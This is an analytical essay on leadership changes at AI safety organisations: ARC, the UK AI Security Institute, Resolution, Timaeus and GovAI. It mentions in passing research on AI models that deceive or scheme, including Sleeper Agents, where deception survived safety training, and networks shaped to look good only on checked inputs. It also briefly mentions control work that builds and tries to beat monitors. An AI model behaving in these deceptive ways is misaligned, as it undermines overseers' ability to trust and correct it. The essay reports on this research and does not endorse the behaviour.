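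The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a condition that is harder to define. Winer's account of the Alignment Research Center's agenda, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes this as a rule against assuming that unobserved behavior resembles observed behavior. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, a crude analysis suggests that its average output is 0, and a hundred test inputs all give 1. Extrapolating from the sample would give an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator with no other information would change its estimate only for the hundred inputs it had checked, giving an average of 100/2ⁿ, which is close to 0 for large n. That answer seems perverse for an ordinary network, but it makes more sense for one that training may have shaped to look good on the inputs people are likely to check.

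ARC asks only to match sampling because some properties of a network are effectively random, so no explanation helps with them. It expects to do much better than sampling on trained networks because they have plenty of structure.

The new goal probably also made the group less dependent on any one person's judgment. Under the old agenda, Christiano and Xu judged a description of the plan by whether it sounded right to them. Now researchers who disagree about an algorithm can run it, measure its error and compare it with random sampling on the same computing budget. Outsiders can do this too. The Alignment Research Center has since launched a public contest with AIcrowd, a company that hosts such competitions, to improve its estimation methods. Winer thinks academics in different fields could each work on a type of network or problem they know well.

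The new agenda still requires judgment from a successor, but less than the old one did. ARC admits that it has no formal definition of "mechanistic" and relies on the team's strong opinions about what qualifies. Someone also has to decide which problem to attack next, and whether success on simple problems is bringing the team any closer to something useful.

The published credit suggests that the team largely chose the new goal without Christiano. ARC attributes the broad conjecture to a 2025 post by Neyman, Lecomte, Wu, Winer, Hilton and Robinson. The underlying ideas are older, though. In 2022, Christiano, Neyman and Xu had already asked whether there could be a general theory of this sort of reasoning and described an early version of the main technique. The 2025 team used good judgment of its own in turning that existing ambition into a target it could test.

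Neyman wrote in the same post that ARC was making theoretical progress faster in 2025 than at any time since he first interned there in 2022. Christiano, the founder, was in charge for more than two years of that period, so if Neyman was right, the group sped up after Christiano left. Neyman was in a good position to judge, having seen both periods from the inside. But he was describing his own project in a post that invited readers to apply for jobs, and the results were not yet ready to publish. Progress may also have seemed faster in 2025 because earlier groundwork was starting to produce visible results.

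His claim gets some support from *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, an outside physicist's account of two weeks at ARC in late 2025. The physicist had followed the old agenda from a distance and struggled to connect it with any experiment he could run. At ARC he found the problems "astonishingly concrete" and the place run much like an academic computer science lab, with projects, regular meetings and papers. He wasn't neutral, since Winer had invited him and he clearly enjoyed the visit, but he had little reason to invent the change.

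### What the new agenda produced

By May 2026 the team had a substantial result. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output, over random inputs, of multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. MLPs are simple networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next.

Their method starts with a mathematical summary of the inputs and works out how each layer would change it, without running any inputs through the network. The summary consists of quantities called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants describe how much the units vary and how they vary together, and higher-order cumulants capture departures from a bell curve. Tracking higher-order cumulants takes more computing time but gives a more accurate answer. In a network n units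 wide, tracking them up to order K reduces the squared error roughly in proportion to 1/nᴷ.

For a network of width n with a fixed number of layers, random sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best method takes time proportional to n/ε² once the required error is small enough, so its advantage grows with the width. The proof applies when the activation function, the rule that turns a unit's input into its output, is a polynomial. The experiments covered more common activation functions. In networks 256 units wide, the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, it started to do worse than sampling at the highest order they tried.

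The results on rare events are closer to ARC's purpose. The method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with an error below 30%, using about as much computing as 5,695 random samples would need. That many samples would usually include no such event, so random sampling would give an estimate of zero.

However, the networks in these tests were untrained. The hard part of the agenda is explaining the structure that training creates, and the method's guarantees don't cover that. When Wu and colleagues used the method to train a small network to imitate another, it worked slightly less efficiently than the standard one.

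Winer wrote that ARC did not fully understand even one non-trivial case of finding structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate. He said simple examples would be a huge win and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag". The team had spent very little time on real-world data or on what exactly an AI should be aligned to. It had mostly set aside mechanistic anomaly detection, one of the two main uses of the agenda Christiano left behind, and Winer doubted that anyone at ARC could say how it would work.

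When a group sets aside part of its founder's program to concentrate on something it can test, it is making deliberate choices. It may also be dropping the parts that nobody still at the organization understands, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the difference.

The May 2026 paper, ARC's strongest result from this period, can't count as work done without Christiano, because he is one of its authors. It lists him as joint senior author with Hilton, under an ARC address, about three months before he announced his return. The author list doesn't show what he contributed or when. He might have joined late and contributed a proof, or advised the project from its start.

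The funding is somewhat cleaner evidence. The UK institute's Alignment Project paid for part of the work, so ARC attracted public money before Christiano was formally back in charge. But Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, commented on drafts of the paper, and he had led research at OpenAI at the same time as Christiano. That doesn't mean he influenced the grant, but someone senior at the institute already knew ARC's founder.

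### Why Christiano came back

When Christiano returned as executive director in August 2026, Hilton stayed on as vice president of research. Christiano said that for the next six months he would work mainly on ARC's research agenda and spend some time advising AI developers and governments, including one day a week at CAISI. He expected ARC to grow quickly and was looking for a chief of staff and someone to lead the automation of its research.

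He argued that the work was worth doing, and did not suggest that ARC had struggled without him. He estimated a 20–30% chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI would break down before AI became broadly superhuman. If that happened, people would probably have only months or years to find another approach, in the middle of a crisis. He thought it made sense to develop a backup in advance, and that ARC's approach was the most promising single option.

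ARC's plan, as he described it, depends on two assumptions. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation for a network's behavior isn't much harder than training the network, which he gave less than even odds.

He thought ARC had about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems made its researchers obsolete. Including smaller benefits, he estimated that its work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He considered this an exceptional return for such a small group. If the work was going to fail, he thought ARC had a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

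Matolcsi had reported in 2025 that people at ARC usually gave their ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success. Christiano's figure is at the bottom of that range, even though it came after what the team regarded as its best year. The two estimates may not refer to the same goals, and rapid AI progress had left less time to reach them. Still, the estimates don't suggest that the progress of 2025 had made success look much more likely, although ARC could now find out faster when it was wrong.

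Christiano made much the same point when he later answered the objections in Matolcsi's first post. He said the plan had become bolder and far more concrete over the previous year. In 2025 ARC might have accepted "a queen is worth nine pawns" as a fact a chess program had learned, without explaining it. It now aims to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system. Its methods should therefore be able to predict how much losing a queen lowers a program's chance of winning, and more accurately than playing out a batch of games would. Only facts about outside data would go unexplained. He also thought ARC no longer had to decide which parts of a network to explain, because a single explanation, learned during training, would work for any typical question about the network.

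The exchange can support opposite conclusions about the handover. Christiano credited the answers to the preceding year's work, most of it done under Hilton. But the team had left Matolcsi's main objection largely unrefuted in 2025, and it was Christiano who publicly answered it. Matolcsi thanked him and said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond properly, so it remains unclear whether the answers would satisfy a well-informed critic.

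### Did ARC still need him?

There is a good case that ARC managed without Christiano. Hilton kept the theory team going and added researchers. The team finished its existing work, listened to a damaging critique, chose a sharper goal and began to get results. It could also defend the agenda to outsiders and raise money for it. On this view, Christiano came back because the project had become more attractive while he was gone. A founder might well rather rejoin a group with a promising, testable idea than one that needed rescuing.

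One reason to think ARC still needed Christiano is that he took back the top job. If he had only wanted to contribute, he could have returned as a senior scientist under Hilton. He became executive director, president and one of three board members. The other two are Ben Hoskin and Buck Shlegeris, who is at Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Hilton is no longer on the board. Christiano was also working on the team's most important paper before the announcement, and the technique it used goes back to his work in 2022. If his advice had been shaping the research all along, ARC never really tested what would happen without him.

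The evidence best fits an intermediate account. The team seems to have been able to choose a good problem and make progress on it, which is more than Matolcsi's description of 2024 would suggest. It is less clear that anyone other than Christiano could connect that problem to the larger plan for aligning AI. Winer's list of neglected topics consists largely of those connections, and Christiano began writing about them almost as soon as he returned.

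A record of how often Hilton's team consulted Christiano between April 2024 and the summer of 2026, and about what, would help most to settle the matter. If he only commented on an occasional draft, the credit would stay with the team, but not if he regularly advised them on what to work on. Early notes on the matching sampling principle would show whether he had suggested it, and a statement of each author's contribution would do the same for the May 2026 paper.

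It would also help to know who proposed Christiano's return. Perhaps Hilton was tired of running an organization and wanted more time for mathematics, in which case we can infer little about the research from the change of titles. If the board asked Christiano back because it had lost confidence in the agenda, or because funders wanted him in charge, that would be much stronger evidence that the group depends on him. Neyman's and Robinson's reasons for leaving would be informative too, particularly if either left over the group's direction.

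Otherwise, Christiano's next absence may be the best test. He has said he might scale his advisory work back up. If he does, the board could have Hilton write a research plan without help during that time.

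## When colleagues follow the lead: Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute and Timaeus

When Irving left the UK institute in 2026, several members of its alignment team went with him, and they founded Resolution together with the leaders of Timaeus, an independent nonprofit. Christiano's team had stayed at ARC, at least at first, when he left for the US government. Irving had left a team once before, at Google DeepMind.

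### Leaving Google DeepMind

At DeepMind, Irving led teams that built the lab's first large language models. He also worked on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a model whose answers people can't easily check. During a project called Sparrow, in about 2022, his team had a model that answered factual questions and was fairly good at not saying racist things, he told 80,000 Hours. After they trained it on poetry, it stayed polite about facts but was "very happy to write incredibly horrible poetry about racism". Partly because of experiences like this, he is less confident than many lab researchers that good behavior in one area will carry over to another.

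DeepMind lost that judgment when he left in December 2023, but it kept the models, the computers and the salary budget, and it could appoint another manager. Irving thinks labs cope fairly well with such losses. In his view, safety researchers tend to believe that nobody else would pursue their agenda, but the lab would probably "pick up the slack" to some degree. This view supported his case, since he was urging lab researchers to join governments or nonprofits. He was also talking about ordinary researchers, who are easier to replace than the person who chooses a team's problems.

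A lab can also replace the labor it loses but drop the line of research. Irving said in 2026 that the labs were doing hardly any theory. If that is true of DeepMind, the theoretical side of his program did not flourish there after he left. But he seems to follow DeepMind less closely than its rivals. When the interviewer asked how the labs shape their models' character, he described Anthropic's and OpenAI's methods in some detail and said he knew less about DeepMind's. New work on debate begun under the team's next lead would be better evidence than his impression.

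Comparisons with DeepMind in 2026 are harder still because so much else had changed. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* describes Sampura Research, a new nonprofit that two former Google researchers are building to work on a problem close to Irving's. They want to combine human and AI judges to catch misbehaving models, and have raised $6.5 million, with another $4.2 million pledged. A DeepMind safety researcher had recently resigned over Google's defense agreements, and Demis Hassabis had handed over the running of the lab to become its chairman. It would be a stretch to attribute any of this to Irving's departure more than two years earlier.

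### What he built at the UK institute

Irving and his colleagues started the Safety Case Team soon after he arrived, then split it into several teams because different risks called for different work. Developers broadly agree on how someone might misuse a model to cause biological harm and have deployed safeguards against it, so the institute's researchers can try to break those safeguards. When the institute began to study how to contain a model that works against its overseers, no developer had defenses to attack, so one group of researchers had to invent some while another tried to beat them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors as defenses of this kind. Alignment is even harder to study by attacking existing defenses, because the failures people fear most have not yet appeared.

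The split probably made the institute less dependent on Irving, because he increasingly advised teams that other people ran. In an early 2026 job advertisement for a new team on the risks of AI agents, the AI Security Institute named Benjamin Hilton (not ARC's Jacob Hilton) as the hiring manager and Irving as the team's adviser. In a 2025 advertisement, it had promised a new manager coaching from research directors "like Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal". Losing an adviser like this would hurt many teams a little, but the harm would be hard to see from outside because each team would still have its manager and projects.

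The alignment team depended more directly on Irving. Its members sketched safety cases for highly capable systems to break the alignment problem into parts. They also ran the Alignment Project, a grant program that was the institute's main attempt to bring outside scientists into the field.

The institute launched the fund in July 2025 with a little over £15 million. By February 2026 new partners had raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The team shortlisted 101 and funded 60, an average of about £450,000 each. The recipients included economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives might keep an AI system in check, and Stanford researchers trying to make the outcome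 of training more predictable.

The program took a lot of expert labor. Staff assessed every application, then worked with the shortlisted applicants on their plans and budgets before outside reviewers saw them. Grantees could also discuss ideas with an institute researcher throughout the project. So if the people who knew the projects left, the fund could lose much of its value even if it kept all its money.

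### The 2026 departures

Irving left because his partner preferred to live in the United States, and he kept an advisory role. Two of his colleagues on the alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, co-founded Resolution. At its launch, Resolution said more of the team's researchers were joining but didn't give a number.

The departures were a small loss of staff for the institute as a whole, but a large one for work on alignment. The AI Security Institute's *About* lists more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. The institute lost its chief scientist and the person who had run the grant program, along with some of the researchers best placed to judge the quality of alignment results.

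It isn't clear whether anyone has taken over as chief scientist, or who now leads the alignment team. Before he left, Irving invited experienced researchers to "come and do my job", so the institute apparently had no successor ready when he announced his departure. In June the institute still listed him as chief scientist, alongside research director Chris Summerfield and chief technology officer Jade Leung. If Summerfield and Leung stayed, they would have given the research some continuity.

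UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reported in August that the institute also had a new director, Henry de Zoete, a government adviser who had helped set it up, and a new chief strategy officer, the civil servant Nate Burnikell. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, was returning to the intelligence agency GCHQ. The announcement named no new chief scientist. By then the government had also abolished the department that housed the institute. These changes will make it hard to tell which later problems come from Irving's absence.

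A replacement may be hard to find. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the institute finds it much easier to hire strong junior people than senior researchers. Pay is probably part of the reason. In March 2026 the AI Security Institute advertised an *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist* post at £65,000 to £145,000. The post was on its Alignment Red Team, which suggests the institute had alignment work outside the group that left. Resolution's *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, advertised in September, pays $236,000 to $930,000, so even the lowest salary is above the top of the institute's range. The jobs aren't equivalent, and Berkeley is expensive, but an alignment researcher who chose to stay in government over joining Resolution would give up a lot of money.

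### Whether the fund continues

In February 2026, DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced that a second round of Alignment Project grants would open that summer. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* later told applicants to expect the same. By August, however, the institute's *The Alignment Project* told applicants that a similar program was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to run other academic grant programs.

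The timing suggests the departures mattered. MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts* describes Holness-Tofts as the fund's head of strategy and operations, and he left in the months when the fund should have been preparing its second round. Any successor would have had to judge hundreds of proposals with fewer colleagues who knew the field.

Money could also explain the delay. The institute reported that the first round had awarded more than £27 million, about all the partners had pledged. A second round would therefore have needed new pledges, whoever was in charge. The change of director and the loss of the parent department could each have contributed to the delay too. The minutes of the decision, or the partners' account of what they were asked to give, would show which mattered most.

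The first 60 projects presumably still have their grants. Some may have lost the researcher who was advising them, unless the institute found a replacement or that person kept helping from Resolution. The AI Security Institute also appointed outside advisers, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser, to guide the fund's direction. They can help preserve the fund's standards, but they seem unlikely to do the daily work.

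The people who left changed strategy too. Irving described the alignment team's work at the institute as a bet on building up the field, and Resolution as a shift toward automated research. The Alignment Project paid scientists at dozens of institutions to try their own ideas. Resolution mostly hires people to work in-house, although it plans to pass on a small part of its grant to outside researchers and shared infrastructure. So even if every member of the old team is more productive at Resolution, none of them is doing quite the same work as in government.

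### Timaeus before the merger

Jesse Hoogland and two colleagues launched Timaeus in 2023 to work mainly on singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded. Many different settings of a neural network's parameters can produce the same behavior, which violates the assumptions of standard statistics. The theory uses the geometry of those settings to predict which solutions a network will learn and when it will switch from one to another.

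Timaeus hoped to use these switches to detect when a model was acquiring a dangerous ability or value, so that developers could intervene during training. Researchers had found abrupt switches in some networks, but nobody knew how common they were or whether the ones that mattered for safety would be large enough to detect. The founders of Timaeus acknowledged that this was the plan's main weakness.

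Timaeus started with a $142,000 grant, no office, and a fiscal sponsor (an existing organization that handles money and legal duties for a new project). Hoogland was executive director, but at first the group also depended heavily on Daniel Murfet, who had established its research agenda. Murfet was outside the core staff and worked as a mathematician at the University of Melbourne.

Murfet, the most important source of Timaeus's ideas, later gave up a tenured post to become its head of research. Independent groups sometimes gain leads from universities in this way, which a list of departures to labs and governments would miss.

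### What happened to Timaeus

Murfet, Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi became founders of Resolution, and other Timaeus researchers joined them. By August 2026 Resolution had "merged with Timaeus", according to *Open Thread 445*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten that included Resolution's appeal for a chief operating officer.

The legal arrangement is less clear. Simplify's *Resolution*, a listing on a jobs website, sometimes calls the organization "Timaeus Research Inc." and says it changed its name from Timaeus in October 2026. The listing is a poor source, since much of it seems automatically generated and the founders had been using the name Resolution since June. Still, a legal name change can come later than a public one, and it would make sense for a new group to use an existing nonprofit rather than wait to set up another. If that is what happened, Timaeus legally absorbed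 Irving's group, although in practice it joined his organization. Corporate filings would show whether it did.

Timaeus's agenda continues in a narrower role. Learning theory is one of Resolution's main research areas, but its founders no longer expect singular learning theory to be enough. They think it might show when to intervene in training, but not what behavior to aim for. Scalable oversight could help with the second question, but it in turn needs a better account of which shortcuts a model is likely to learn. Timaeus had always planned to broaden its research, so the change isn't necessarily a retreat.

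The leadership changed more. Timaeus used to decide how much to spend on singular learning theory and when to abandon it. Its founders are now part of an organization where research directors report to Irving and learning theory competes with other areas for money. There is one fewer independent group, although no lab hired Timaeus's leads away and their colleagues did not have to carry on without them.

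The people who moved may well do better work, as the inventors who moved together after a bankruptcy did. The Timaeus researchers kept their colleagues and their shared subject, and the alignment researchers from the UK institute kept some of theirs. If the same effect holds here, the harm falls mainly on those who stayed in London.

### How Resolution works

Resolution calls its structure federated. A handful of research directors report to Irving, and each runs an area with substantial freedom over its direction, culture and hiring. In his interview, Irving listed six areas: learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, agent foundations, philosophy, and personas (the recurring patterns of character in a model's behavior). The list can change depending on who joins.

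The founders aimed for the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, and had nearly 30 after a couple of months. They had hoped to raise $100–150 million at first. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant exceeded that and was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. The $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs gives Resolution a reason to grow quickly. Growing quickly is sensible if good researchers are available, but if they aren't, the money could tempt directors to lower their standards.

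The agent foundations team is the best test so far of how much freedom the directors have. It studies the basic theory of minds and agents, including how a system can reason about itself or other agents. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen named its members as himself, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. They continue a tradition that began largely at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older nonprofit in Berkeley. Gillen argued that people who build AI, unlike engineers in most fields, cannot reason precisely about situations they have never seen.

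Gillen's announcement is unusually lukewarm about his new employer's main ideas. Resolution is betting heavily that AI can speed up alignment research. Gillen thought this was worth trying but didn't know how much it would help his team, and he had worried that such work might also make AI more capable. He considers delaying or stopping the race to superintelligence a higher priority in general than technical safety research. He also wrote that joining was not a "moral or technical endorsement" of everything else at Resolution, and that the organization planned to publish some of the discussions that followed.

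A group that wanted only loyal staff probably wouldn't have hired him. His team also arrived with its own research problems and its own way of judging results, so it doesn't need Irving to tell it what to work on. The philosophy team is at an earlier stage. It has a research lead who interviews candidates, but in September it was still developing its agenda and planned for early hires to help shape it.

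### The case for one large group

Resolution's main argument for its size is that partial successes in different areas can fill each other's gaps. Suppose researchers prove that honesty is the best strategy in some form of debate once neither debater can gain by changing tactics. The proof is useless if training never brings real models to that point. Learning theorists might be able to work out whether it would, and the debate's designers could then change the rules.

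If two organizations exchange ideas like this every six months and superintelligence is three years away, they get about six rounds. Colleagues who eat lunch together could manage that in a week or two. But some of Resolution's staff work remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere, so not everyone will be at those lunches. The founders' best example also partly counts against their case, because the UK institute's alignment team and Timaeus discovered how well their ideas fitted together while they were still separate organizations.

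The argument from automation seems stronger. AI systems can now do serious mathematics and run experiments, but someone has to build the tools that direct them and catch their mistakes. One engineering team can do this for six research areas at much less than six times the cost of doing it for one. Irving also expects basic results, such as a good mathematical model of how AI systems game their training, to be useful across areas. Security costs can be shared too, whereas a group of five could hardly afford the protections that a lab might demand before sharing an unreleased model.

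Resolution's founders also credited the success of small teams to "research focus, opinionated leadership, distinct cultures, low coordination overhead". The federated structure is meant to keep these advantages. Irving found the UK institute less bureaucratic than DeepMind when he joined, partly because it was small, but thought it became somewhat more bureaucratic as it grew.

Separate groups also make different mistakes, an advantage that is harder to reproduce inside one organization. If one group's lead wrongly gives up on an idea, another group can still pursue it with money from a different funder. ARC found its more testable goal with only about half a dozen researchers, and did not have to persuade the directors of five other programs to pay for it. At Resolution, someone must eventually decide which areas get more people and computing time, and researchers will notice what that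 person likes. Resolution's founders admit that the pull toward uniformity they see at the labs could affect them too.

Irving says he would not put everything into one favorite approach, even if time seemed very short. He thinks it makes sense to keep funding several areas because extra computing power brings diminishing gains in any one of them. He also expects people to argue about how soon superintelligence will arrive until perhaps a week before someone builds it, so there may never be an obvious moment to abandon the other approaches. And he thinks staff would work badly if they feared losing their jobs without warning. These are good reasons, but a successor might not share them.

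### Where the dependence went

Resolution spreads some parts of the lead's job among more people and concentrates others. The August appeal for a chief operating officer described what the new person would take on and what they would share with Irving.

| Part of the job | Who does it at Resolution |
|---|---|
| Choosing problems within an area | The research director |
| Hiring researchers | Mostly the research directors |
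| Dividing money among areas | Irving, with the chief operating officer |
| Attracting senior scientists | Irving and Murfet, whose reputations the founders cite as a draw |
| Raising money | The chief operating officer, after a first grant from one funder |
| Relations with frontier labs | The chief operating officer |

If this works as planned, Irving's departure would do less damage to any single research project than Christiano's could have done to ARC in 2024, when only two people understood ARC's plan. The directors would still have their own plans, and Murfet has already led research at another organization. Someone would have to take over deciding how to divide money between areas, which may be the hardest job to hand over because it requires a view of the whole field.

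Losing a director might also be less serious than losing the head of a separate nonprofit. The team would keep their salaries and tools, and could ask researchers in neighboring areas for advice while they looked for a new lead. But a five-person area can depend on its director as much as any small nonprofit does. A complexity theorist can't easily step in for Garrabrant, for example, so the organization may have nobody else who can judge the area's results.

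The larger danger is that one departure could affect every area at once. Suppose five equal groups each have a 10% chance of losing their lead in a given year, and a group loses half its output when its lead leaves. The expected loss across all five is 10% × 50%, or 5%. If the groups merge, colleagues can help when a director leaves, so the area loses only 30% of its output and the expected loss falls to 3%. But there is also a 10% chance of losing the head of the whole organization, which reduces every area's output by 20%. That adds 2%, bringing the total back to 5%.

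The average is the same, but the merged organization is much more likely to have a year in which all its areas suffer. If the separate leads leave independently, the chance that all five groups suffer in the same year is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. In the merged organization it is at least one in ten. The harm to each area in such a year would be smaller, and the merger would be the better option if colleagues helped more or the head had a weaker role. But Resolution has only one funder, Coefficient Giving, and losing it would also hurt every area at once, a risk that is greater if Coefficient Giving's confidence depends on Irving himself.

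A 10% chance is plausible. Irving called the UK institute his favorite job so far, but left after about two years because his family needed to move, which more autonomy or pay would not have prevented. Resolution's directors could also leave, and they might take their teams with them. Gillen and his four colleagues arrived as a group with a shared tradition, and they could leave together too.

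## When a lead leaves for a frontier lab

Frontier labs often hire researchers from independent alignment organizations, but cases in which they hired the person in charge are hard to find. This section covers only people who founded or directed an independent group, or set its research agenda, and then took a job at a frontier lab. It excludes staff researchers, who leave much more often. Losing a good researcher hurts a small group, but its lead is still there to decide what to do next and whom to hire.

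The clearest example of a founder leaving for a lab comes from AI governance, a related field. None of the most likely candidates in alignment passes the test.

### Checking the candidates

Ethan Perez, now at Anthropic, worked with the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI but doesn't seem to have led it. FAR.AI says in *Ethan Perez* only that he "previously collaborated" with it. He earned a doctorate at New York University and joined Anthropic in 2022, according to 80,000 Hours' *Ethan Perez*. FAR.AI's *Team* page still lists its two co-founders, Adam Gleave and Karl Berzins, as chief executive and president.

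Evan Hubinger is a closer example of a lead leaving for a frontier lab. He spent three years at MIRI before joining Anthropic in January 2023, and he had his own influential line of research. But he was a research fellow and did not run the institute. In *Why I'm joining Anthropic*, Hubinger wrote that he had nothing in particular against MIRI, had not substantially changed his beliefs about AI safety, and thought things were "heating up".

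The leads of several similar groups have stayed. Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, was still its chief executive in autumn 2026. Apollo tests whether models scheme, that is, secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend. Forethought's *Ryan Greenblatt* lists him as chief scientist of Redwood Research, and Beth Barnes has stayed at METR through a change of managers. Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026, but I don't count that as a move to a lab because he still runs ARC.

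So there is little support among the best-known groups for the fear that labs are taking the heads of independent alignment groups, but the sample is small. If each of four groups had a 10% chance per year of losing its lead to a lab, the chance that none would lose one in three years would be 0.9¹², or about 28%. An absence of cases is therefore compatible with a serious risk.

The best-known groups are also a biased sample, because a nonprofit that closed after its founder left would no longer have a team page to check. University groups could be losing leads too. Perez has worked with Sam Bowman's group at New York University while at Anthropic, according to Underline's *Ethan Perez*. If a professor with a group like that leaves for a lab, the students may lose their supervisor even though no nonprofit has lost its director.

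### GovAI after Allan Dafoe

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) studies how governments and companies should manage AI. It is not an alignment group, so it can serve only as a comparison. Its founder and director, Allan Dafoe, left for DeepMind in 2021, long enough ago to see how the group has done without him.

GovAI was then part of the University of Oxford. When DeepMind offered Dafoe a senior role, the university said he could not hold both posts. GovAI explained that its status as an Oxford research center depended on his appointment, so the group would lose its legal host when he took the new job. A lead's usual duties would not have revealed this kind of dependence, but a board can look for it by asking which contracts and affiliations would lapse if the lead resigned.

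GovAI became a nonprofit. It had already considered this, partly to reduce paperwork and partly because most of its members worked outside Oxford. But the change took years. GovAI first operated under a fiscal sponsor, and 2025 was its first full year as an independent organization.

Dafoe was originally going to stay on as co-leader, but by the time of the relaunch, Ben Garfinkel was leading the organization as acting director. Dafoe had become president, advising the group and working on some of its research. Garfinkel had spent five years with GovAI and its predecessors, starting with the research group at Yale that grew into it.

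Garfinkel had already criticized the field's founding arguments in public, so he probably did not need Dafoe to choose his research problems. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2020, he argued that classic arguments about AI risk often relied on vague abstractions and toy thought experiments, though he still thought work on AI safety and governance was valuable.

Authority seems to have passed to Garfinkel fairly completely. GovAI's *Conflict of Interest* policy gave him the final say on most decisions while Dafoe chaired the advisory board. Dafoe still described himself as a trustee in July 2024, but the annual report for 2025 does not list him on the board, and GovAI's *Allan Dafoe* page now lists him as an affiliate. Garfinkel is still executive director.

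GovAI's annual reports give a rough picture of the group before and after the handover.

| Period | People | Research | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, under Dafoe | 9 core researchers and 21 affiliates | 2 major reports, 15 academic publications, 5 opinion pieces or blog posts | Grants from three main funders |
| 2021, the handover | Garfinkel becomes acting director | New research continues during the move | $3.8 million raised |
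| 2023 to early 2024 | 25 people, including operations staff | More than 60 outputs in 15 months | $3.9 million spent in 2023 |
| 2025 | 40 full-time staff, including visitors | Research team grows from 11 to 17 | $11.9 million spent |

The 2020 total was 22 items. The later period averaged about 48 a year, more than twice as many. But there were more researchers in the later period, and the later count also includes blog posts, policy submissions and papers to which GovAI's staff only contributed, so the increase doesn't show that researchers became more productive.

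GovAI's growth may owe more to timing than to the change of director. Governments became much more interested in AI in 2023, when Britain held the first global AI Safety Summit, and GovAI had spent years preparing to advise them. It might have grown just as fast under Dafoe. But it had to raise money, hire people and choose new subjects without him as director, and it seems to have done all three well.

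GovAI's agenda moved toward practical policy. In 2020, it worked on topics such as cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems could help solve cooperation problems, and the "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to share extremely large profits. By 2023, it was focusing more on rules for frontier models and on controlling AI through computing hardware. In 2025, it set up teams on risk management and on how people might misuse AI to cause serious harm.

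Garfinkel was not solely responsible for this change. When GovAI announced its plans to leave Oxford, the member helping to set up the nonprofit noted that the group's research had already become more useful to policymakers over the previous year or two. The search for a chief of staff was a more direct sign of the new leadership's priorities. Soon after Garfinkel took over, the group started to reduce its dependence on him by looking for someone to take on many of the director's duties.

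GovAI did well on the usual measures of a handover, but I would be cautious about expecting the same from an alignment group. GovAI's researchers worked on many fairly separate questions, so someone could write a paper on export controls without knowing how Dafoe would have approached it. At ARC in 2024, most of the research contributed to one plan that only two people fully understood. Dafoe also remained available as an adviser for several years, so his departure was less abrupt than his change of employer suggests.

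### Whether the research continues inside the lab

A lead's old agenda might continue at the lab, in which case the field would lose less than the group. Hubinger was not MIRI's lead, but his move is useful evidence because he took a recognizable research program with him.

That program concerned inner alignment, or whether the goal a model learns matches the one its developers trained it to pursue. A model with a different goal might behave well during training and badly later. At MIRI, Hubinger was free to publish and to work with people elsewhere. In *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, he promised to try to publish anything he didn't think posed a meaningful risk, after checking it for possible harm.

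Evan Hubinger leads the Alignment Stress-Testing team at Anthropic. The MATS page *Evan Hubinger* cites *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* as an example of his theoretical work and *Sleeper Agents* as an example of his experiments. *Sleeper Agents* took up a worry from the first paper. It trained language models to be deceptive and found that the deception could survive safety training. The research program therefore seems to have continued and become more experimental, which makes sense at a company with large models and plenty of computing power.

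Anthropic's decision to publish *Sleeper Agents* is encouraging, since a company that relies on safety training might prefer not to publicize the weaknesses of that training. But the paper described a general problem rather than a safety flaw in a particular product, so publishing it may have done Anthropic little harm. A finding that a model it was about to sell was deceptive would be a harder test of its willingness to publish. Published papers also can't show how many projects a lab stopped or kept private.

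There is less evidence in Dafoe's case, but his job has kept him close to his old subject. Dafoe says in *Select Recorded Talks* that he oversaw DeepMind's tests for dangerous capabilities and its work on risk assessment, strategy and governance. GovAI had advised institutions like DeepMind from outside, whereas Dafoe could now influence one directly. Some of that influence would not be visible to the public, because an internal memo that changes a decision might never be published.

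One strand of his research had links to DeepMind before he left. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, published in 2020, had several DeepMind researchers among its authors and led to a $15 million foundation for the subject. GovAI highlighted the paper in its report on 2021. Because the foundation can fund work at many institutions, research on cooperative AI no longer depended on either GovAI or DeepMind making it a priority, so it was well protected against a founder's career change.

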